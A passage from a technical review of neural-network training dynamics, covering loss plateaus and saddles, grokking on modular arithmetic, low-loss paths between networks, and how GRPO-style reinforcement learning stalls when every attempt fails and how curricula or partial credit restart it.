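Kumar also proved that, with high probability, this happens for a family of targets. During the plateau, the alignment score rises by at least 0.5 and the refitted error falls by more than 0.399. The theorem assumes inputs drawn from a bell curve, exact gradients from unlimited data and extremely small initial weights, and the network's width may have to exceed the number of inputs. It guarantees only a very small later fall in loss, about four parts in 100 million in the simplest case. The theorem doesn't cover the gated target above, so the only evidence for that target comes from the simulations.

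A second, weaker theorem covers SwiGLU units, a type of gated unit common in current language models. It shows only that the single most influential direction lines up with the target while the loss is flat.

Computing the alignment score requires knowing the right directions in advance, and nobody knows them for a real task. Refitting the output weights requires only examples with correct answers, so it is the more practical measure for a trained model.

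### Seven explanations for one plateau

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, looked for hidden progress in a small transformer and tried to find out what kept it on its plateau. The model has four layers and about 600,000 parameters. The task uses random strings. Each six-character base string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct.

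Within a few hundred steps, the loss fell to almost exactly ln K, which is 3.0 nats for K = 20. A model has this loss if it has learned which K answers belong to a base string but ignores the selector and guesses evenly among them. The loss then stayed there, often for thousands of steps, before dropping sharply to nearly zero. This delay is visible in the training loss, unlike the delay in grokking, where a network memorises its examples long before it generalises.

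Sahasrabudhe tested seven explanations, rejected six and found the seventh test inconclusive.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise carries the weights over a barrier | More noise shortens the wait | The wait became longer |
| The model learns one base string after another | Some strings reach high accuracy early | None of 200 did by half of the waiting time |
| More possible answers make the task slower | The wait grows with K | No effect with the number of examples held fixed |
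| Gradients from different base strings cancel | The wait grows with the number of strings | No such growth |
| Wrong labels push the model off the plateau | Label errors shorten the wait | The wait became longer, but label errors also make the task harder |
| Escape needs no nonlinear units | A linear network leaves the plateau | It was still there after 30,000 steps |
| The landscape becomes more uneven as K grows | The ratio of largest to smallest curvature rises with K | Inconclusive |

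The plateau lasted longer with more examples. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps. Across a wider range, its length grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 1.2. Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for this exponent.

The result on noise is more surprising, because noise should help a network cross a barrier. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which also increases the noise, lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 32 examples lengthened the wait from 1,000 to 23,200 steps, mostly because each step processed fewer examples. The slowest batch size needed 1.8 times as many examples as the fastest.

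Most of these results come from a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe used three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait ranged from 22% to 71% of the average, so a factor of 1.8 is weak evidence. The effect of the learning rate also depends on dataset size. With 20,000 examples, raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 increased the average wait from 5,750 to 30,300 steps. With 5,000 examples, three higher rates gave no consistent trend. The experiments are therefore good evidence against noise-driven barrier crossing in this task, but weaker evidence that noise always prolongs a plateau.

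Measurements of curvature support the saddle explanation. During the plateau with K = 20, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction, but this curvature was about 560 times weaker than the strongest upward curvature. Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise mostly pushes the weights along the steep directions, which makes the shallow downward direction harder to follow. Nobody has yet measured the direction of the noise in this model. Maleknia and Sato mention another way noise can prolong a plateau. In a network with two hidden units, random sampling of the data can make both units behave alike, which brings the network back towards the saddle.

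The simple formula greatly overestimates the escape time for this transformer. The downhill curvature was about 0.005 and the usual learning rate was 0.001. At these values, plain gradient descent would need about 1.4 million steps to enlarge a component a thousandfold, but the model escaped the plateau after a few thousand. One likely reason is that Sahasrabudhe used AdamW, a training method that rescales the step for each weight.

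### Signs of change inside the transformer

To see when the model began to use the selector, Sahasrabudhe swapped the selectors among the examples and measured how much the loss rose. Early in the plateau, swapping made no difference. On average, the effect appeared about halfway through the wait for the loss to drop. Part of this lead comes from the thresholds, because the effect counted once it reached 0.1 nats, while the drop counted only once the loss had fallen by half of its plateau value, or 1.5 nats for K = 20.

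The change seems to begin in the first layer's attention heads. Before the transition, switching off any single head raised the loss by less than 0.03 nats. During the transition, switching off one head raised it by 1.72 nats for K = 20, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. The two figures were much closer for K = 10, at 1.41 and 1.30, so it is uncertain whether one head leads the change.

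On the plateau, successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At the transition, the similarity rose to about 0.8. Accuracy then improved for nearly all base strings in the same period, as one would expect if they share a mechanism.

A task with an obvious order does not always produce a staircase. In another experiment, Sahasrabudhe used two selectors, one to narrow 20 possible answers to four and another to choose among those four. The loss fell from ln 20 to nearly zero without an intermediate plateau. Both selectors gave the model a signal from the first step, so it did not need to learn one before the other.

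A visible plateau does not mean that a task is slow to learn overall, either. The reverse task, in which the model is given the answer and must produce the base string, is unambiguous but took 1.7 to 4.4 times as many steps, possibly because it requires memorising each pair separately.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models show a related change when they form induction heads, which Farid lists among the abrupt transitions in training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. This is one way to do in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

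An induction head usually relies on the previous-token component that Howe used for forecasting. Without that component, the induction head lacks the input it needs, so improving either one alone may bring little benefit. This resembles a leap of two, although a leap counts input variables rather than network components. In Howe's models, Sahasrabudhe's transformer, and the transformer that Gopalani and Hu trained on sums, the network's use of its input changed before the main drop in the loss.

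Rawal and DeWeese mention studies that found nearly stationary stages in simplified attention models and in-context learning. They also mention step-shaped loss curves that researchers observed in vision transformers and other image networks when they varied settings such as the scale of the initial weights. Plateaus of this general kind therefore also occur outside fully connected networks, but their similar shape does not show that the same formula determines their length.

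### From small networks to large models

The exact results are for systems much simpler than a large language model. The leap and escape theorems apply to fully connected networks, and Sahasrabudhe's transformer is thousands of times smaller than a model with billions of parameters. There are three main obstacles to applying the theory directly to large language models.

Calculating a target's leap requires writing the target as a sum of products of independent inputs. Words in a text depend strongly on one another, and nobody has expressed an exam such as MMLU in this form. Abbe and colleagues leave other kinds of input distribution to future work. For now, we can say that an ability seems to need several things at once, but we can't calculate its leap.

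The escape formulas also assume plain gradient descent or gradient flow, while developers commonly train large models with methods such as AdamW. The mismatch of more than a hundredfold in Sahasrabudhe's experiment shows how much this difference may matter.

A large model learns many skills at once, and its overall loss averages over all of them. If a skill affects one token in 1,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, the overall loss falls by only 0.003 nats, which is easy to miss. Many plateaus in separate skills could therefore add up to a smooth training curve. This would be consistent with the bend in MMLU scores during a steady fall in pre-training loss, but it is not evidence that saddles caused the bend.

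Researchers could test the main idea without knowing the exact leap. For a skill that has a plateau, they could train matched models on the same amount of data, with and without examples of an intermediate step. They could also train a wider model without those examples. If the small-network theory carries over, the intermediate examples should shorten the plateau far more than the extra width.

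## How a trained network moves from one solution to another

Leaving a saddle usually takes a network to its first good solution. A network can also get stuck later, when it already fits its training data but a better solution exists. There is a true barrier between the two solutions only if every route to the better one passes through states worse than the current one, even though switching seems to mean giving up a solution that works.

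### Grokking

The best-studied case of such a switch is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported it in 2022, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) repeats their experiment. A small transformer receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output their sum modulo 97, which is the remainder after division by 97. A random half of the 9,409 possible sums are used for training, and the other half test whether the network has learned the rule. The network soon gets every training sum right but does no better than guessing on the others. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the held-out sums also rises to nearly 100%.

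In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network computes after grokking modular addition. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds numbers by adding their angles, so sums automatically wrap around at the modulus. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them by multiplication, as in the formula cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b. It does this on several circles at once, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers.

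The training examples alone hardly distinguish the two solutions, because both get them right. What usually makes the difference is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηγ)θ(t) − η · (update from the loss)

Here γ is the strength of the decay and η is the step size. If η is 0.001 and γ is 1, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves in about 690 steps. Memorising needs more weight than the rule does, because it stores each answer separately. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation of grokking, in which a memorising circuit that forms quickly competes with a general circuit that forms slowly but needs smaller weights. As the general circuit contributes more to the output, the memorising one can shrink without any loss of accuracy on the training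 examples. The training loss stays near zero while the total size of the weights falls.

Like weight decay, the gradient of the loss can keep changing the weights after training accuracy reaches 100%. Tian and colleagues point out that the loss can still fall at that stage. For example, a correct answer with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and raising the probability to 0.999 reduces the loss to about 0.001. The weights change more and more slowly as the loss falls.

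### Three stages and the strength of weight decay

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery*, divides grokking into a crossing, a plateau and an escape. The main experiment used a one-layer transformer, addition modulo 97 and 30% of the sums as training data. Yang attached a probe to the network, a statistical model that tries to sort the network's internal states into clusters but doesn't influence its training. The cluster centres initially lie at the same point. This arrangement becomes unstable once

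β > 1 / λmax

where 1/β is the squared width of a cluster and λmax is the variance of the internal states along their widest direction. In other words, the states have spread out enough for the probe to gain by separating the centres.

With a weight decay of 1, the crossing happened at step 37 on average, and the network had memorised its training sums by about step 253. The plateau lasted until about step 8,900, when accuracy on the held-out sums jumped to nearly 100%. Within a few hundred steps, the internal states for each answer became about 20,000 times more tightly clustered relative to the distance between answers.

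Yang interprets the plateau as a long stay near a saddle, but the calculation establishes a saddle in the probe's loss, which is a different surface from the network's loss. The crossing also came at about step 36 in runs without weight decay, none of which grokked during the experiment, so the crossing doesn't show which runs will generalise.

The strength of the decay, however, had a large effect on the waiting time. Each row below is an average over three runs.

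| Weight decay | Steps until the network generalised | Decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 11,600 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 11,200 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 11,400 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 17,600 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 14,700 |
| 0 | Not within 50,000 steps | – |

The waiting time varies by a factor of more than 16, but the product in the last column varies only by a factor of two. The network therefore generalises after roughly the same total amount of shrinkage, however quickly that shrinkage happens. Yang's own fit is slightly steeper, with the waiting time proportional to the decay to the power −1.23.

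Yang says the runs without decay never escaped, but they ended at step 50,000. The runs with a decay of 0.1 and 0.2 had not escaped by then either. They escaped only because Yang let them continue for up to 200,000 steps. The experiment shows that generalisation without decay takes more than 50,000 steps in this set-up, if it happens at all.

More data shortened the wait even more than strong decay did. With half of the sums in the training set instead of 30%, the network generalised after about 1,250 steps.

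### Slow drift or escape over a barrier

Yang also tested whether the network had to cross a barrier. If noise carries the network over a barrier that weight decay lowers steadily, the waiting time should fall exponentially as the decay gets stronger. The best exponential fit predicted about 88,000 steps at a decay of 0.1, far below the observed 147,000, while the power law predicted 152,000. The power law's prediction at a decay of 0.2 was 26% too low, but it fitted the whole series much better than the exponential did. A simpler reason to doubt the barrier is that Yang computed each gradient on the whole training set, so there was no minibatch noise to carry the network over it.

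Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing grokking to glass, whose molecules move extremely slowly towards a more stable arrangement. They trained one-layer transformers to compute x² + y modulo 67. After memorisation, the distance the weights moved in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 to about 0.01, and later towards 0.0001. The path became almost straight, and copies of a network given slightly different disturbances stayed close together. Earlier work in the same line found that the training loss falls steadily between the two solutions and that general solutions occupy a much larger part of the weight space than memorising ones, and neither result suggests a large barrier.

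If slow movement of the weights delays generalisation, disturbing them should speed it up. Chan and colleagues tested this by swapping randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer whenever the path became too straight. They made about 1% as many swaps as there were weights in the layer, and counted a swap only if the training loss stayed below its initial value. With swapping, networks generalised after about 650 passes through the data, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. Adding strong random noise had a similar effect. These networks had no weight decay, so decay can bring about the switch but is not required.

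*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), however, suggests that there is a barrier. It describes generalisation as an escape from a temporarily stable region, because the loss curves more and more steeply to the sides of the training path during the plateau. But a narrow channel that leads slowly downhill would also have steep sides. They show that the network is confined sideways, which is compatible with the straight paths that Chan and colleagues measured, but they do not show that anything blocks the way ahead.

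The training data can matter more than the landscape's shape. Tian and colleagues changed only which sums went into the training set, keeping mirror images such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 together in either the training half or the test half. With this split, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low in all ten repetitions. The training set is as large as in a random split but less informative, because it contains at least one version of only about 50% of all distinct sums, compared with about 75% for a random half.

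This cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks in Yang's experiment generalised from a random 30% of the sums, which covers only about 51% of the distinct ones. The networks and training settings differed, so longer training or stronger decay might also have worked on the mirrored split.

Tian and colleagues regard grokking as a sign that the training data are scarce relative to the size of the model. In related experiments on powers instead of sums, networks with little data tended to memorise. With more data, a growing share learned the training and held-out examples at about the same time. Researchers have also produced grokking in image recognition, for instance by training on only 1,000 handwritten digits and starting with unusually large weights. It is less clear how often grokking occurs in large language models, which would have to memorise an enormous amount of text before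 going through the same sequence.

### The cost of crossing a barrier with noise

When there is a true barrier, noise may eventually push the weights over it. The formula that Farid applies to the average waiting time can be written as

t ≈ τ · e^(ΔU/T)

where ΔU is the height of the barrier, T is the strength of the noise and τ is the typical time between attempts. The next table assumes one attempt per training step and ten steps per second.

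| ΔU/T | Average number of steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 22,000 | 37 minutes |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 years |

Doubling the noise halves the ratio of barrier height to noise, which in this example cuts the wait from a year and a half to 37 minutes. Training longer helps much less. In N steps, the network is likely to cross barriers up to a height of about T · ln N, where T is the noise level, so going from a million to a billion steps raises that height by only 50%.

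Noise that is too strong also throws the network out of good solutions. The formula ignores the fact that minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Evolving populations follow a different formula, which depends on both the number of harmful mutations along the way and how harmful they are.

Farid tested the exponential law on text generation, where a model can get stuck repeating the same phrase. The barrier is the repeated token's lead over the next most likely token, and the noise is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. In the models GPT-2 and Pythia, the temperature needed to escape a loop fell roughly as 1/ln N, where N is the length of the text, as the law implies. This supports the law for sampling text but does not test it for training, because the weights do not change during sampling.

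### Low-loss paths between networks

If barriers were common, two networks that start from different random weights should end up in separate valleys. To look for a barrier between them, researchers can mix their weights in varying proportions and record the loss of each mixture. *BUMP* (2026) defines the height of the barrier between networks A and B as

max L((1 − s)A + sB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

where s runs from 0 to 1. This works when both networks have about the same loss. For a move to a better solution, the definition in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) is more suitable, since it compares each mixture with a straight line between the two losses. Suppose the loss falls from 1.0 through 0.6 to 0.2. The first formula gives a barrier of 0.4 although the path leads downhill all the way, and the second gives zero.

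A straight line between two separately trained networks often crosses a barrier, but this is partly an artefact of how the units are numbered. Suppose a network has two hidden units that do different jobs, and a second network has the same units in the opposite order. Both networks compute the same thing, but halfway between them each unit is a blend of the two jobs and may do neither. *BUMP* mentions a 2023 result by Ainsworth and colleagues, who reordered the units of one network to match the other and found straight paths without a barrier.

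A curved path between two trained networks can avoid loss barriers even without reordering their units. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues connected separately trained image networks by curves along which the loss stayed low. Tian and colleagues did the same for pairs of transformers that had grokked modular addition. In ten repetitions, the loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Tian and colleagues conjecture that all good solutions to this task form a single connected region. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) also treats such connections as usual and explains them partly by symmetries such as reordering units.

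One way in which extra parameters remove barriers can be worked out directly. Take a network with one hidden layer in which half of the units solve the task with method A, while the others are idle because their output weights are zero. Changing the input weights of the idle units has no effect on the output, so they can take on the weights for method B at no cost. The output weights then shift gradually from A to B:

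output = a · A(x) + (1 − a) · B(x), with a falling from 1 to 0

For the usual loss functions, the loss of such a mixture is never higher than the same weighted average of the two losses. If A has a loss of 0.5 and B a loss of 0.1, the loss halfway between them is at most 0.3. A network with enough idle units therefore always has a path from A to a better B on which the loss never rises.

The extra units remove the barrier, but gradient descent may still fail to find this path. While the output weights of the idle units are zero, their input weights receive no gradient, so nothing guides them towards method B. Larger models can also have more ways to fit the training data without learning the rule. Tian and colleagues found that increasing the model's size reduced the overlap between the solutions that fit the training data and those that fit the held-out data.

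A path between two solutions may be hard for noisy training to follow even if the loss stays low along it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured the curvature of the loss along such paths. Between two trained networks, the loss stays low but the low-loss region gets narrower, and noise tends to push the weights back towards the wider part. The effect appeared in ResNet-110, an image network with 110 layers, and became stronger late in training. It was present even along straight paths between networks that had shared the first part of their training.

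This effect could be large. With the same idealised noise as in the escape formula, doubling the curvature in n directions shrinks the room available to the weights by a factor of 2^(n/2). That factor is about 1,000 for 20 directions and 5 × 10⁸ for 58, the latter matching the effect of a barrier with ΔU/T of 20. Stronger noise does not help, because it widens the range of movement by the same factor in both parts of the valley. This may be less of an obstacle for grokking, because the earlier work cited by Chan and colleagues found no such narrowing between the two solutions.

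### Algorithms without useful intermediates

One objection from circuit design is that some algorithms have no useful versions between them. The ordinary way to multiply two two-digit numbers takes four small multiplications, which for 23 × 45 are 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5. Karatsuba's method takes only three. It calculates 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45, then subtracts to get the middle term, 45 − 8 − 15 = 22. Both methods give 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035.

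Someone who converts a circuit from the first method to the second by changing one connection at a time will break it on the way. If they remove the multiplication 3 × 4 before its replacement is ready, the result is 915. Similarly, changing any single connection in a memory chip makes it worse, even if changing a whole row and column together would improve it.

The reply is that a network can build the second method beside the first. For Karatsuba this takes only one additional multiplication, because the two methods share 2 × 4 and 3 × 5. Once the network also calculates 5 × 9 = 45, it can mix the two versions of the middle part:

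middle part = a · (10 + 12) + (1 − a) · (45 − 8 − 15)

This equals 22 for every value of a, so the network gives the correct answer at every point as it moves from one method to the other. It can move gradually because its weights can take any value in between. A digital circuit can't do this because its connections are either present or absent.

However, because the answer is correct at every point, the loss is flat and doesn't push the network toward the second method. Something else has to favor that method. A penalty on each multiplication in proportion to its strength would work, because the total falls smoothly from four to three as a goes from 1 to 0. If the penalty counted every active multiplication in full, the total would first rise to five, creating a barrier again. In grokking, weight decay provides the smooth kind of penalty.

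The harder problem is how the network starts to calculate 5 × 9, since a half-finished version of this step contributes nothing reliable. The circuit for modular addition is easier to build in stages. With a single circle, the correct answer already gets the highest score, though the nearest wrong answer scores 99.8% as much. Each added circle with a different spacing can widen the margin. The general solution in grokking therefore has useful intermediate stages, so the fact that networks find it does not prove that a network could find Karatsuba's method in the same way.

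So if the network has spare units, the objection doesn't establish that barriers are unavoidable. It is still a reason to doubt that training would find the missing part. One could test this by training networks on multiplication with a smooth penalty on the number of multiplications, once from random weights and once with the extra product already in place. If only the second group switched to Karatsuba's method, the obstacle would be finding the missing part, not the transition itself.

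### Large learning rates

A large learning rate offers a way out of a narrow valley that needs neither noise nor a downhill path. In a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent changes the distance x from the bottom according to

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · x(t)

If the learning rate η times the curvature λ is greater than 2, the weights overshoot the bottom of the valley by more at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 150, each step halves the distance to the bottom, while at 250 each step increases it by half until the weights leave the valley. Doubling the learning rate halves the greatest curvature at which the weights can settle.

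Farid reports that, in practice, networks often train right at this limit. In a small transformer, several curvatures exceeded it by 5% to 14%, but training did not diverge because the curvature along the actual steps stayed at the limit. Farid compares a sudden spike in the loss to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley.

Such a throw takes the network out of a narrow valley but not necessarily to a better solution, and wide valleys are not always better than narrow ones. Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022 that grokking occurs almost only near the start of a series of spikes in the training loss. But Tian and colleagues observed the same spikes with their mirrored split, where the networks never generalised. In Sahasrabudhe's experiments, a higher learning rate even lengthened the plateau.

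The writer Gwern takes the idea much further in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an explicitly speculative essay. Gwern suspects that current language models settle too early in nearby solutions that rely heavily on memorising. He proposes training far larger models, with more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion, on a small and very diverse collection of text of about 100 million words. The learning rate would repeatedly rise very high, to move the model out of its current solution, and then fall, to refine the next one. Gwern expects the model to perform poorly for most of training and then to generalise much more like a human.

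The essay reports no experiment that shows this, so it remains a conjecture. Evidence from small networks supports parts of it. Extra parameters can open paths around barriers, and a high learning rate does keep training from settling in narrow valleys. But the experiments by Yang and by Chan and colleagues suggest that the switch in grokking is mainly a slow drift, which a network can complete without being forced out of its first solution. These experiments also used tasks with a short exact rule, and nobody knows whether most of what a language model learns has a comparable general solution elsewhere in the landscape.

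Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic and scoring small models only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, so that memorised easy cases do not hide the difference. The new schedule would succeed if errors on these problems fell faster with scale than under ordinary training, even if the model was worse on average at first. Under the proposal, results should be poor until late in training, so anyone who runs this test should fix the budget in advance. Otherwise, they could always blame a failed run on stopping too soon.

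## Reinforcement learning when every attempt fails

After a network has memorised its training examples, weight decay and the remaining loss can keep changing its weights. Reinforcement learning doesn't always provide a signal for further change. The clearest case is when a model fails every attempt at a task. Each attempt gets the same reward, so the rewards provide no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

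### How GRPO compares attempts

A common method for training on verifiable rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an attempt is, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, explain that this roughly halves the memory and compute that training needs. Each training step has four stages:

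1. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the effect of a single update, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

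The formula for the advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose a group has 16 attempts and one of them is right. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one has −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model does not learn to avoid what it has just tried. The optional penalty still applies, but it can only pull the model back towards its starting point. The advantages are also zero if all 16 attempts are right.

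If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed results is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With 16 attempts, this is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and only 0.16% when p is 0.01%.

### The wait for a first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each step makes N attempts, the first success comes after about 1/(Np) steps on average. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems per step with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts per step. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The table applies these figures to different values of p.

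| Chance of success per attempt | Average wait | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 steps | 1 hour |
| 1 in a million | 1,300 steps | 4 days |
| 1 in a billion | 1.3 million steps | 11 years |

The figures assume that the chance of success is the same for every problem and stays constant during the wait. The wait also depends on luck. If the chance of success is one in a million, there is a 37% probability that 1,300 steps pass without one.

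It is hard to know in advance which row applies. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, those 12,800 failures rule out an average success rate above about 1 in 4,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true rate could still be one in 10,000, which means an hour's wait for a success, or one in a billion.

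A flat reward curve can have other causes. When the reward is zero, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends checking, among other things, the program that extracts the model's answer, because a faulty extractor can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), training can also stall after some success because GRPO gradually suppresses rare words, such as "wait", that open new lines of reasoning.

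### Ways to supply a signal

When the wait is too long, developers have to change something other than the number of training steps. The main options differ in what they add and what must already exist for them to work.

| Method | What it supplies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Different rewards for different failures | A score that rises on the way to a full solution |
| Graded tasks | Successes on easier problems | Easier problems that need the same method |
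| Worked examples in the prompt | A better chance of success at the start | Solved problems and a model that can learn from them |
| Hints | The first part of a solution | At least part of a correct solution |
| Experience replay | Repeated use of past successes | At least one success |

Some methods that appear to give partial credit still depend on complete successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this with a search puzzle. The model receives a list of connections forming a star with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to give the path from the centre to a particular tip. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path during training.

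VinePPO, one of the methods tested, gives credit for individual reasoning steps. It has the model finish the solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. The step's credit is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. If every attempt from both points fails, both rates are zero, so the step gets zero credit.

A second method lets a different model finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, which gave a non-zero signal for roughly half of the steps or more. The model in training still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers reasoned too differently from the model in training. A third method, which rewards a group of attempts for containing at least one success, also failed.

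All three methods worked on a smaller star with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO's failure on the large star follows from how it calculates credit. The evidence against the other two is weaker because it comes from one model and partly from Prakash and Buvanesh's own versions of methods whose official code was unavailable.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

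Programming problems allow partial credit, since a program can pass some test cases and fail others. Sun and colleagues used this in DELTA, a collection of artificial programming tasks. Some of the tasks are based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others.

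Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 of them with three reward schemes.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rose for about 100 steps, then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then 1 or 0 | Below 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a rise to nearly 100% |

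The model from the third scheme solved all 100 test puzzles. At the reported speed, 550 steps take less than two days, while a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt would take about 11 years to succeed once.

Training in the second scheme may have stalled because some bad programs earn a lot of partial credit. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests whose correct answer is "accept". Changing it into a real solution may at first reduce the number of tests it passes, which would create a barrier. Under the strict reward, the bad program earns nothing, so changing it can't lose any credit.

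The 450 flat steps need not mean that the model was learning nothing. About Np attempts succeed at each step. Suppose that every success raises p by a small fraction a. While p is small, it then grows by about

a · N · p² per step

p is squared because a higher p brings more successes and also makes each success raise p by more. Starting from p₀, it takes about 1/(aNp₀) steps for p to become large. If p₀ is 0.01% and a is 3%, p stays below 1% for about 430 steps and then passes 50% in fewer than ten. The 3% is a guess that fits the observed wait, so the agreement isn't evidence for that value. But the formula gives a long plateau and a sharp rise for any small a, without a separate moment of discovery. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the model discovering the key strategy, and the reward curve alone isn't enough to tell which description is better.

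The formula also implies that halving the starting chance doubles the wait, so a warm-up that raises this chance can matter even when the share of full solutions still looks like zero afterwards. Near a saddle, by contrast, halving the starting component only adds a fixed number of steps.

Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of curve with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and on other tasks. But their published settings use a single random seed, so the figure of 450 steps comes from one run. A warm-up failed on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and no program passed every test.

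### Which problems the new skill transfers to

A model may learn a method that works only on problems like those in training. Sun and colleagues tested for this on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving polygons. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve a few of the basic problems, so they trained it with the strict reward from the start. Its success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

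| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy, one level harder than in training | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
| Problems that need a new kind of solution | Near zero |

The last row includes balls that follow perfectly periodic paths, which occur only when the ball's speed and the polygons' rotation match exactly. The high scores on combinations may reflect the type of task. Sun and colleagues point out that a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code, but a new combination in mathematics may require a new idea.

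These results measure how far a skill spreads once training has produced it. The model started above zero on this task, so they do not show whether a skill learned from complete failure would spread as far. There is a separate dispute over whether such gains generally go beyond what base models can do.

### Easier tasks that use the same method

Partial credit isn't available when a task has only one answer to check. Prakash and Buvanesh found that their model could learn the ten-branch puzzle if half of the training problems were smaller stars with five branches of five nodes. They used an ordinary reward for correct paths and did not change the training method. Training only on the smaller stars produced a model that solved about 65% of the ten-branch puzzles.

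The easier problems had to require the same kind of search as the hard ones. When half of the training problems had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches on the large stars as well. When that half instead had five branches of only two nodes each, the model learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

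Sun and colleagues found a similar difference between two families of *Manufactoria* puzzles of about the same difficulty, each used as an intermediate stage before the pattern puzzles. Puzzles about matching more complicated patterns led to near-complete success, but puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold did not. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which intermediate stage will help.

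### How wide the steps between tasks can be

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works out how the spacing between easy and hard problems affects training. In its model task, the prompt lists L operations, and a small transformer must apply them one after another to a starting state. The transformer can already carry out each operation but has to learn which one comes next. The reward depends only on whether the final state is right.

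Let d be the number of possible states and Δ the difference in probability between the correct next state and an unrelated one. Once Δ is large enough compared with the model's other errors, the reward and the gradient follow approximately

reward ≈ 1/d + Δ^L

gradient ∝ Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The term 1/d is the chance of a lucky guess. The next table gives the relative strength of the gradient for three lengths.

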